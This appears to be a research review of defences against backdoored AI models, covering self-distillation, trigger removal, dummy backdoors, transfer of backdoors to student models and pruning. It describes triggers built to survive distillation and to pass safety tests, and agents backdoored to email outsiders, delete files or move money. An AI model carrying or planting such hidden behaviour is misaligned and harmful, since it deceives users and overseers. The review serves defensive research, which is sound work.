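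An anchor made of ordinary conversation also contains few prompts that mention killing or weapons, so a model can match its old answers on the anchor and still refuse harmless questions that mention them. For the main Llama run, the researchers replaced half of the anchor's 1,000 prompts with safe ones that resemble harmful requests, taken from collections that don't overlap with XSTest. Llama ended with less over-refusal than Qwen, but the two runs differed in other ways, so it's impossible to tell how much of this was due to the new prompts.

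## Can a backdoored model be cleaned by training it on its own answers?

Consistency training works on jailbreaks because a developer can write both the plain prompt and the version wrapped in a jailbreak. A defender who downloads a backdoored model can't write the triggered prompt, because only the attacker knows the trigger. The student that takes the least compute to train starts from the backdoored weights, and training it to copy the model's answers to ordinary prompts gives a gradient that averages zero. Methods that do clean such a model add another source of training signal, such as correctly labelled examples, a trigger recovered from a suspicious prompt, or a second backdoor that the defender plants and then removes.

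### Image classifiers

Early work on this problem used image classifiers. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, assumed that the defender has a backdoored network and 5% of the original training images, all clean and correctly labelled. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the network on those images, then freezes it to use as the teacher. The original backdoored network is the student, and it trains on the same images to give the correct labels and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

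At each layer, a classifier of this type holds a stack of grids, one for each visual feature it has learned to detect. Squaring the numbers and adding them up across the stack gives a single grid, the attention map, with high values where the layer responds strongly. (This is unrelated to attention in a transformer.) If A_T is the teacher's map and A_S the student's, the loss for that layer is

‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

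where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers. The full loss is the student's cross-entropy on the true labels plus β times the sum of this quantity over three points in the network.

Suppose a map has only four positions. The teacher's values are 3, 4, 0 and 0, and the student's are 4, 4, 0 and 2, because the student still responds a little to the corner where the trigger would go. Dividing each set of values by its length, 5 for the teacher and 6 for the student, gives 0.60, 0.80, 0 and 0 for the teacher and 0.67, 0.67, 0 and 0.33 for the student. The loss is 0.37, and most of it comes from the corner. Doubling all of the student's values would leave the loss unchanged, so the student can reduce it only by changing how its response is distributed across the positions.

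Across six attacks, neural attention distillation (NAD) cut the average attack success rate from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning on the same images without the attention loss left attack success at 37.4%. The true labels therefore account for about two-thirds of the reduction, and NAD is only partly self-distillation. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning worked this well because random cropping adds black edges to the images, which may resemble the black-and-white trigger in one of the attacks. If so, the clean data happened to include correctly labelled images with something close to a trigger. They also tuned β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do.

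Self-attention distillation needs no separate teacher. In *From Toxic to Trustworthy*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) attach small classifiers to intermediate layers of the backdoored network. They train these on the true labels, push each one's attention map towards that of the deepest layer, and discard the classifiers after training. On PreActResNet-18, which is unusually hard to clean, this lowered average attack success from nearly 100% to 4.5%, compared with 49.5% for NAD.

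A second stage reduced attack success to 1.9% and raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. It uses the poisoned training images, but replaces their labels with the network's own confident predictions. This is closer to training a model on its own answers, but it presumably works only because the first stage has already weakened the backdoor. Before the first stage, the network confidently predicts the attacker's chosen label for an image with the trigger.

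NAD became less effective as attacks improved. Zhang and colleagues report that NAD and every other defence they tested, except their own, failed against ATTEQ-NN, an attack published the year after NAD. Their own 4.5% figure also calls for some caution, because they tested their defence only on attacks that were older than it. *NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) later compared five leading defences on six attacks and found that each failed against at least one.

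Huo and Wolter propose another form of self-distillation that uses traces a backdoor leaves in the network's less likely answers. A backdoored network shown a picture of a dog with the trigger may answer "truck", but "dog" usually comes second. They train a second network on the first one's probabilities after removing the class given by the label, which weakens the link between the trigger and "truck". A few clean images then help the two networks learn from each other. But the method needs the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have.

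### Further training of a backdoored language model

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for the finding that safety training can leave a language model's backdoor in place. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: some planted behaviours survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better. That would fit the coverage argument, because a model can satisfy this training by producing the planted behaviour only in response to the exact trigger.

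Huang and colleagues studied what happens to a backdoor when a defender adds another one. They used Qwen3-8B as an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. In one backdoor, the agent emailed an outside party when the system prompt placed the user in Reykjavik. Other triggers were a range of internet addresses, a language such as French, or a formal style of writing. Other responses included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. The researchers also trained the agent to announce each type of trigger with a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", so that they could measure whether it recognised a trigger separately from whether it acted on it.

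They first installed an "unknown" backdoor, A, then fine-tuned the model to add backdoor B, with a different trigger and response. They planned to unlearn B afterwards, hoping that A would disappear too. They ran 115 experiments, and fine-tuning successfully installed B in 100 of them. Adding B had these effects on A.

| Effect on A | Cases | Behaviour when A's trigger appears | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
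| Erased | 56 | A's action in under 5% of tests, and little recognition | Common, with no clear predictor |
| Rerouted | 19 | A's action in at most 5% of tests, but recognition in at least half | 10 cases with triggers of the same type, 9 with different types |
| Weakened | 10 | Between these levels | No clear predictor |
| Preserved | 15 | A's action in at least 50% of tests | Only when the triggers were of different types |

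A never survived intact when both triggers were locations or both were languages. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, so fine-tuning on B probably replaced the action that followed it. Among the cases of rerouting, A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time in 6 of the 10 with same-type triggers, but in only 2 of the 9 with different types. In some of the 56 "erased" cases, the announcement had gone but A's trigger still set off B's action, so the figure somewhat overstates how often the model became safe.

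The text used to plant a backdoor also seems to affect how long it lasts. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived well, with attack success between 54% and 77%, and planted them again using examples written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but fine-tuning on B erased four of the five. Planting two to four backdoors in the same model made them harder to remove. Later fine-tuning erased only 28 of 78 (36%), and most of the extra survivors were rerouted or weakened.

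Other models wrote the training examples, so this was not self-distillation. The new data also taught the agent to look for a trigger and act on it, which is far from ordinary fine-tuning. Training on clean text does much less. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), a control run on ordinary web text left the backdoors' attack success unchanged, though it lasted only 20 training steps and a longer run might have done more.

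### Training away a trigger the defender has found

A defender who finds the trigger can write a prompt with and without it, which makes consistency training possible again. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this with UNMASK, a method described in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. A masked diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, predicts every position at once and fills the blanks in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. It can also fill in a blank in the middle of a prompt, which helps the defender find the trigger.

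UNMASK blanks out each token of a suspicious prompt in turn and measures two things. One is influence, the change in the model's first predictions for the answer, measured by KL divergence and averaged over the five positions that change most. The other is independence,

m/(m + c)

where c is the probability the model gives the token when it can see the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. An ordinary word fits its context, so c is larger than m. With c = 0.2 and m = 0.01, independence is about 0.05. For an out-of-place trigger with c = 0.00001 and m = 0.0001, it is about 0.91. The token with the highest product of influence and independence is the suspected trigger.

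Removal then uses a frozen copy of the backdoored model as the teacher. The teacher answers an ordinary prompt x, and the student, which starts from the same weights, answers both x and x with the suspected trigger t inserted. The loss, added up over the positions in the answer, is

KL(p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x + t)) + β KL(p_T(x) ‖ p_S(x))

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The first term is consistency training with the trigger in place of jailbreak text, and the second is a benign anchor.

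Wang and colleagues trained with β = 1 for 600 steps on 512 ordinary prompts, without needing correct answers or a clean model. They tested 40 backdoored models, covering two attacks and four model families, and reported the results in 12 groups. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%. Another language model rated the quality of answers to clean prompts from 1 to 5, and the average barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. The largest drop was from 3.76 to 3.38, on Dream-7B with a backdoor that inserts chosen content.

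This is strong evidence that self-distillation can clean a model that starts from backdoored weights, provided the defender has the trigger. Copying may not explain all of the improvement, though. One backdoor made LLaDA-8B comply with harmful requests. Before removal, the model complied with 18% of the test requests when the trigger was absent, so a student that copied this behaviour perfectly would have stayed close to 18% when the trigger was present. The repaired student complied with only 5%.

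The researchers didn't test removal with a wrongly identified trigger, but we can use the loss to predict what would probably happen. If the method picks a word that the model already ignores, both terms of the loss are close to zero from the start, so the student hardly changes and keeps its backdoor. If the method picks a word that matters, such as "not", the first term trains the student to ignore it. The student then loses some useful ability and still gets no direct training on the real trigger. In either case, attack success measured with the wrong trigger would be very low, so the defence would appear to have worked.

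Such mistakes could be common in practice, even though the detector is accurate. It caught 99.3% of prompts with a trigger at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, and it picked out the right token at least 94% of the time in every group. But if one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, the detector would correctly flag about 99 of every 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about 2% of its warnings would be real. A defender could check a suspected trigger by inserting it into unrelated prompts, where a real trigger should keep producing the same strange behaviour.

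Triggers made of several words are harder to find because the method blanks out one token at a time. Detection fell to 61% for a content-inserting backdoor triggered by the phrase "beautiful butterfly gone". The method also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so a defender who tests a model only on clean prompts before releasing it would not find the trigger. A defender could apply the same removal loss to an ordinary chatbot, but would need a different way to find the trigger.

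### Removing an unknown backdoor by way of a known one

A defender who can't find the trigger can still work with one they choose. Bouger and colleagues tested whether teaching a model to ignore one trigger also makes it ignore others. They used six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words that made the model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write in capitals or lower case, or output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

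To remove one backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of web texts and trained the model to continue each text as its human author had. This is ordinary fine-tuning, not self-distillation, because the targets come from the original text. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the least affected, with attack success staying near 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor.

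Bouger and colleagues explain this pattern by how similarly two removals change the inside of the model. For each component ℓ, they measure the average change d(ℓ) that a removal makes to the component's activity on prompts with a particular trigger. The distance between removals i and j is

Σ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

summed over all components. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when its changes came close to those that removing the other directly would make. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success averaged 0.93. However, the calculation needs the other backdoor's trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor has gone.

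The transfer also worked between backdoors from different stages of training. Gaperon's developers planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining, and removing a lower-case backdoor that Bouger and colleagues added later weakened both. That is encouraging for a defender who receives a finished model. But each trigger consisted of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore that pattern. Removing one of these backdoors might not weaken another whose trigger is, for example, a writing style.

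*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied triggers and assumed instead that the defender knows what the attacker wants but not the trigger. If the attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests, the defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with the same effect but a known trigger, the word "BadMagic". The defender then fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". The table compares attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after this procedure and after simple fine-tuning on refusals.

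| Attacker's hidden trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| A particular sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

Both defences train on refusals of harmful requests, so the large difference between them suggests that planting a known "dummy" backdoor and training against it helps. Iwahana and colleagues found that triggers for the same behaviour change the model's internal activity in similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers. Training against the dummy trigger may therefore disrupt something that the hidden backdoor also uses. Removal was much less reliable when the two backdoors produced different behaviours. For example, training against a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not dependably remove one that made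 it answer harmful requests.

General helpfulness, scored from 0 to 10, rose slightly on Llama, from 5.30 to 5.44 in the random-string test, but fell from 4.63 to 4.04 on Mistral-7B. The researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords in 99 test answers per condition, so differences of a few points in the refusal rate mean little. A general helpfulness score could also miss over-refusal, which is a particular risk here because the last stage of training uses only refusals.

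Huang and colleagues tested the same strategy on agents without assuming that the defender knows the attacker's aim. After adding backdoor B, they trained the agent to carry on with the user's task when B's trigger appeared. Afterwards, the original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they instead trained the agent to announce the trigger and decline the malicious action, the rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. Adding B had already disabled many of these backdoors, so the figures don't measure the effect of unlearning alone. One cleaned model behaved normally, but the activity in its middle layers still showed traces of the old trigger.

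None of these three methods for unknown triggers uses self-distillation, but they could. A defender who plants a dummy backdoor knows its trigger, and could remove the backdoor with UNMASK's two-term loss, using the model's own answers to the same prompts without the trigger. The defender wouldn't need human-written continuations or standard refusals, and the second term might reduce the damage to ordinary answers. The defender could also skip the trigger search, which is the part of UNMASK that depends on a masked diffusion model. Whether this also removed an unknown backdoor would still depend on how much it had in common with the dummy.

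## Does a backdoor pass to a different student?

A defender who doesn't trust a model's weights can train another model on its answers and use that model instead. This student can be an existing model, such as a clean release of the same chatbot, or a new one with random weights. Neither starts with the teacher's backdoor, so the defender only has to avoid copying it. According to the coverage argument, this should be easy when the trigger is rare, because the training prompts will hardly ever contain it. That holds fairly well for backdoors designed without distillation in mind, but much less well for backdoors whose designers considered it.

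### Older backdoors mostly stay behind

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) used six backdoored versions of Llama 2 from earlier research, all meant to comply with harmful requests when their trigger was present. Each served as the teacher for a clean copy of Llama 2 Chat 7B, which learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on Alpaca, the Stanford dataset of 52,000 instructions. The researchers gave every model 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and a language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

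| Backdoor and its trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Teacher, without | Student, with trigger | Student, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: one rare word | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| MTBA: any one of several words | 10.3% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA: several words together | 36.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Sleeper: a phrase giving the year as 2024 | 21.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| VPI: a mention of OpenAI | 19.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
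| Poisoned human feedback: "SUDO" | 93.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

No student complied more than 5.7% of the time, and adding the trigger raised a student's rate by at most 3 percentage points, or about nine answers in 300. The backdoor did not pass to the students, though the "SUDO" student did copy a general weakness from its teacher. That teacher scored 38% on the general knowledge test MMLU, against 46% for the original Llama 2, and its student also fell to 38%.

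The test was fairly easy for the defence, though. In five of the six teachers, the backdoor trigger worked only 10% to 37% of the time, so there was little to pass on. The student also already had Llama 2 Chat's refusals, so it didn't have to learn them from the teacher.

### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues attribute the failure to the rarity of the trigger words, which occur in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all. They tested this explanation by assuming an attacker who expects distillation and can guess roughly which public dataset the defender will use. The attacker's trigger combines several words that are each common in that dataset but seldom occur together. Because the complete trigger is rare, the teacher's answers to the training prompts look normal. But each word slightly raises the probability of the planted response, and a student that copies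 the teacher's probabilities copies those small increases too.

An idealised example shows how they can add up. Suppose the planted response is to answer in French. For an ordinary English prompt, the odds of a French answer are one to a million, and each of three trigger words multiplies them by 100. One word brings the odds to one to 10,000, and all three make them even. If 5,000 training prompts contain exactly one of the words, the teacher's sampled answers have a 61% chance of including no French. But a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities is given the raised figure for all 5,000 prompts. If it learns the same multiplier for each word, it will answer in French half the time when all three appear.

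In the main experiments, the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. When both the attacker and the defender used Alpaca, the student complied with 23.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 1.9% of those that didn't. The next table shows the results when the attacker prepared for more datasets. ShareGPT is a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and CodeAlpaca is a set of programming tasks.

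| Attacker prepared for | Student trained on Alpaca | On ShareGPT | On CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 13.8% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| All three | 16.9% | 59.9% | 36.9% |

The highest figure, about 60%, is still well below the teacher's 99%. An attacker who guesses the wrong dataset succeeds much less often, but still sometimes succeeds because common English words appear across datasets. A backdoor that made the model answer in French passed more strongly. A student trained on Alpaca answered in French 62.8% of the time with the trigger and 1.9% without it.

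Ordinary safety testing would not have exposed the backdoor in these students. The student trained on Alpaca gave harmful answers to about 10% of harmful requests when its teacher was clean, but to only 1.9% when its teacher was backdoored and the trigger was absent, so a defender comparing the two would have chosen the backdoored one. Its rate was probably lower because the attacker had also trained the teacher to refuse when the trigger was absent.

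More training did not help either. In a version that trained a small add-on to the student's weights, attack success rose from 13.3% after one pass through the data to 30.3% after four.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment that varied how often the trigger words appeared. The researchers removed every Alpaca example that contained a trigger word, trained a student on the rest, then put the removed examples back in stages. Attack success rose as more examples were restored. Most of the increase came from examples with exactly one trigger word, which were by far the most numerous, rather than from the few that contained the whole trigger. The training set also grew at each stage, so more data may account for a little of the rise. But in the ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca experiments, the backdoor passed to the student even though the complete trigger never appeared in the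 matching dataset.

This weakens the coverage argument considerably. A defender can correctly calculate that the whole trigger is unlikely to appear in the training prompts and still train on thousands of prompts that contain part of it.

### Students that became unsafe without the trigger

De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with other pairs of models, and in two of those pairs the student's refusals broke down more generally.

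| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, with trigger | Without | French answers, with trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

With the trigger, the Qwen student complied with 63.3% of requests, the highest rate of any attack, but it also complied with 45.3% without the trigger. The trigger made no difference to the Mistral student. Both students were far less safe than their teachers, which had complied only about 4% of the time without the trigger.

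The students may have learned to give harmful answers somewhat more often without learning to connect them to the trigger words. Or distillation may have weakened their refusals for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Students trained on maths problems with a clean Llama 3 teacher gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, twice as often as students trained on the other datasets. In either case, the attack is no longer hidden, because a defender would notice a model like this with a routine test.

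The French results matter more for the choice of student. Mistral comes from a different company and has different weights, yet it answered in French 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without. Using a student from another model family evidently does not stop the backdoor from passing on when the prompts contain parts of the trigger and the student has access to the teacher's probabilities.

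### Copying probabilities and copying text

The defender can withhold those probabilities by training the student on the teacher's sampled text instead. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They planted a backdoor that made Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B refuse every request containing a trigger, then trained students on 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 sequences of numbers. Each model family had one student the same size as the teacher and one smaller student. The figures below are averages over the four students and four triggers.

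| Training | Refusals when the trigger is present |
|---|---|
| None (original students) | 2.2% |
| Teacher's text, number sequences | 2.1% |
| Teacher's text, ordinary questions | 1.3% |
| Teacher's probabilities, number sequences | 9.9% |
| Teacher's probabilities, ordinary questions | 31.0% |

The backdoor didn't pass to students trained only on the teacher's text. When students trained on the teacher's probabilities, it passed to all of them to some degree, and most strongly when the trigger consisted of common words, where the Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% of the time. Text alone did pass on other knowledge. Teachers trained on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, raised their students' average score from 26.3% to 31.1% through written answers to unrelated questions. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that such knowledge changes a teacher's probabilities at many points, whereas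 a backdoor barely changes them unless the trigger is present.

A backdoor with a rare trigger can still pass to the student. The rare word "BadMagic", which De Muri and colleagues had found harmless to the student, here produced refusals in 41.5% of cases when Gemma-4B learned from the teacher's probabilities. In both experiments, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on clean prompts. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Gemma teacher's backdoor was stronger. The Gemma teacher obeyed the word every time, while the Llama 2 teacher obeyed it less than a quarter of the time. Refusing everything may also be easier to pass on than complying with harmful requests.

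The measured attack success rate depended heavily on how the researchers scored refusals. The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, but Mansurov and colleagues found that sentence in none of the students' answers, because the students refused in their own words. A defender who looked only for the attacker's exact output would have recorded an attack success rate of zero for a student that obeyed the trigger 85.5% of the time. Most of these experiments used a single random seed, so the individual percentages are less reliable than the gap between text and probabilities.

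### Why shared starting weights matter

In the last experiment, students learned to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions. When the trigger was present, students of the teacher's size refused about 41% of the time, and smaller ones about 21%. Size may explain the gap, but the larger students also started from the weights the teacher had before it was backdoored, and research on subliminal learning gives a reason to think this matters.

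The owl experiment comes from Cloud and colleagues, who introduced subliminal learning in 2025. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a system prompt gave the teacher a preference for owls, and the student acquired it from the number sequences when both came from the same base model. The transfer failed when the base models differed, for instance when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

The theoretical explanation concerns a single small training step. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let fine-tuning move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student trains on that prompt with squared error and learning rate η, its weights move by

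s = η JᵀJΔ

To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply the two movements together:

Δ · s = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change Δ, whatever the prompt is about. It moves at least partly in the same direction whenever the fine-tuning altered the teacher's outputs on that prompt. If Δ came from a gradient step on some task, the student's loss on that task also falls or stays the same, even though the student is never trained on it.

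For example, suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at 1 in the teacher and the student, and fine-tuning moves the teacher's to 1.3 and 1.4. The student trains only on the input (1, 0), where the teacher's output is 1.3 and its own is 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the student's first weight rises to 1.15. Its output on (1, 1), an input it was not trained on, then rises from 2 to 2.15, a little closer to the teacher's 2.7. If fine-tuning had changed only the teacher's second weight, the two models would have had the same output on (1, 0), and the student's weights would not have changed.

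A well-hidden backdoor resembles the second case. It barely changes the teacher's outputs on ordinary prompts, so JΔ is small there and has little effect on the student. The argument also assumes small steps and identical starting weights. If the student comes from another base model, the gap between the two models' outputs includes every other difference between them, and the student has a different J. The product can then be positive or negative, so transfer isn't guaranteed.

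### Can a trigger pass through unrelated data?

Most follow-up work has dealt with simple preferences or a general tendency. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises Schrodi and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on rare "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. It also reports that hiding these positions from the student mostly removes the transfer. A defender would need a clean version of the teacher to find these positions.

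Dubiński and colleagues did test a triggered behaviour. They trained a teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise, which it did about 95% of the time. The teacher then continued number sequences, and students from the same base model learned to match its probabilities on about 90,000 of them. The sequences contained no names and no French, but the students still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. They also did so on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had not seen in training.

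This result is more worrying for a defender than those with common-word triggers, because no part of the trigger appeared in the data. However, the researchers set up the experiment to favour transfer. They discarded the sequences that the clean model would have written identically, then kept the half most characteristic of the backdoored teacher. They also trained only the attention layers, which had strengthened transfer in other tests. Even so, the results for the three students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%.

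Training on text instead of probabilities made the transfer much weaker but did not prevent it. With 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, a student reached 17.0% and then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. It first answered in French only after about 3.4 million examples. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 sequences, so their finding that the backdoor did not transfer through text may not hold for the much larger datasets that developers use to train chatbots.

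Dubiński and colleagues used a different skill, counting letters, to measure the effect of starting weights. Training a Qwen student on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. When the student was Nvidia's Nemotron, its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% when the teacher had no special training. Direct training brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill. The team did not repeat the backdoor experiment across models, but the letter-counting result fits the theory and the failed owl experiment.

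Choosing a student from another model family therefore seems to prevent this hidden kind of transfer, or at least to weaken it greatly. The student can still learn about trigger words that occur in its prompts, as the French-speaking Mistral model did.

### Fresh students can still acquire a backdoor

Random starting weights remove the shared starting point altogether. They don't help much, however, if the student copies too much of the teacher's internal activity. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MEDIC*, gave early evidence of this with image classifiers. They trained a fresh network of the same design as the backdoored one on a small set of clean, labelled images. Besides learning the labels, the new network had to reproduce the old one's activity neuron by neuron. For each image x, the extra loss was

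Σ wᵢ(x) ((aᵢ − bᵢ)/σᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activity of neuron i in the old and new networks, and σᵢ is how much that neuron normally varies. The weight wᵢ(x) is the square root of the product of two scores, one for how unusually active the neuron is on that image and the other for how strongly it affects the classification. If the scores are 0.64 and 0.25, the weight is 0.4. If either is zero, so is the weight, and the new network can do what it likes with that neuron.

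Averaged over nine types of backdoor, this reduced attack success to 8.5% and lowered accuracy by about 2%. Without the importance weights, attack success was 36%, even though none of the images contained a trigger and the student had started from random weights. Xu and colleagues explain that a network forced to match every neuron tends to end up with much the same weights as the original, including those that detect the trigger. Distillation from outputs alone imposes far fewer constraints, which is an advantage here, although it needs more data.

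A fresh student can also learn a backdoor from outputs alone if ordinary data contains the trigger. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a backdoor for classifiers trained on ImageNet. It links the attacker's chosen label to a pattern that many ordinary photographs already contain, such as a common appearance of one small region. Most attackers add an artificial pattern to images, but this attack doesn't alter any training image. When a defender uses clean photographs for distillation, many of them contain the pattern, so the teacher labels them wrongly and the student copies those answers.

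The paper compared the natural-pattern attack with four standard attacks. The students had a smaller design than their teachers, so they could not have inherited the teachers' weights. The standard attacks succeeded on 96% to 100% of images with the teachers and on less than 1% with the students. The natural-pattern attacks succeeded on almost every image with the teachers and on 94.8% to 99.0% with the students. (The paper's summary gives more than 96% throughout, but one of the four results is lower.) The gap between the two kinds of attack on the students is far larger than any in the language experiments, and it shows that an attack's success on the student depends on whether the distillation data contains the trigger.

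The choice of distillation images made little difference. The trigger worked every time on students trained on COCO, another collection of photographs. It worked at least 94.8% of the time on students trained on computer-generated images, even though they classified only about 15% of ordinary images correctly. But attack success fell to zero when the distillation images came from 50 ImageNet categories that did not include the attacker's target. This may be only weak evidence that the backdoor was removed, because a student trained without images from a category is unlikely to predict it anyway.

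This attack leaves traces in the teacher. When the attacker relabelled 3% or 5% of the training images, the ResNet-50 teacher's accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 74.6% and 73.1% respectively. The backdoored teacher should also assign ordinary photographs to the attacker's category far too often, since a clean classifier with 1,000 categories assigns about 0.1% of images to each. A defender could probably notice this by counting the teacher's answers before distillation. The common-word triggers for chatbots leave much fainter traces, because each word shifts probabilities without usually changing the answer.

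### What a fresh start costs

For language models, the best evidence that a fresh student doesn't acquire its teacher's unwanted traits still comes from experiments on hidden abilities. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, a fresh student copied a teacher that had never learned the ability. Developers seldom have such a teacher, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tested more realistic ones. They started with a model that had about 87% accuracy across all four arithmetic operations and used standard unlearning methods to suppress multiplication and division. The best method left the model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division.

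Before distillation, a little fine-tuning brought the suppressed ability back. After distillation into a fresh network, it returned much more slowly, and for some methods almost as slowly as in a model trained on filtered data. The students' resistance to relearning depended on how well the unlearning had worked. A cruder method left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and distillation then added less resistance. The approach appeals to developers because the unlearning step needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires someone to check all of it.

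The student needs as many training updates as the original model did. Lee, Foote and colleagues reduced this number by starting from a damaged copy of the teacher instead of a fresh network. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair. How far they shrank the teacher's weights mattered much more than how much noise they added, and shrinking alone often worked.

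On Gemma-2-2B, a model of more realistic size, the researchers shrank the weights by a quarter and repaired the model with text amounting to 0.015% of its pretraining data. This made the suppressed knowledge of biological and cyber weapons harder to recover, but the model lost some general knowledge. A few rival methods achieved a similar balance without damaging and repairing the model. The researchers suspect that they trained it too briefly. If so, the method needs a lot of training on large models as well as small ones.

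Unlike these abilities, a backdoor can't be suppressed in the teacher before distillation unless the defender knows the trigger, so the student's protection depends on the trigger being absent from the training prompts. When a damaged copy is repaired on ordinary prompts, the training is unlikely to rebuild a backdoor with a rare trigger, but it could restore one triggered by common words along with the useful behaviour. Some of the backdoor might also survive the damage, and none of these experiments measured how much damage a backdoor can withstand.

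## What pruning and quantisation do to jailbreaks and backdoors

Shrinking all of a network's weights before distillation damages useful abilities along with any backdoor. Compression, which scasper suggested alongside distillation, can be more selective, because pruning removes only the weights or neurons that seem to matter least. Engineers already compress models to save memory, so a safety benefit would require almost no extra work, but they could also make a model less safe without noticing.

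### Backdoors in idle neurons

Many image classifiers use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Suppose a backdoor relies on a neuron with z = x − 0.9, where x is the brightness of one corner of the image. The network adds 100 times this neuron's output to the score for the attacker's chosen label. If x stays below 0.9 on clean images, the neuron outputs zero on them. A white square in the corner raises x to 1, so the neuron outputs 0.1 and the label's score rises by 10.

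This neuron gets no gradient on clean images. Its output stays at zero when its incoming weights change slightly, and changing its outgoing weight has no effect because that weight is multiplied by zero. Training on clean images therefore leaves the backdoor in place, whether the targets are true labels or, as in distillation, a teacher's answers. But pruning the neuron removes the backdoor without changing the network's answers to those images.

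In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this idea on three networks. The triggers were sunglasses for a face recogniser, a noise pattern for a spoken-digit recogniser, and a Post-it note for a traffic-sign classifier. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records each neuron's average activity in the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that scans the input for local patterns. The defender then deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs drops too far.

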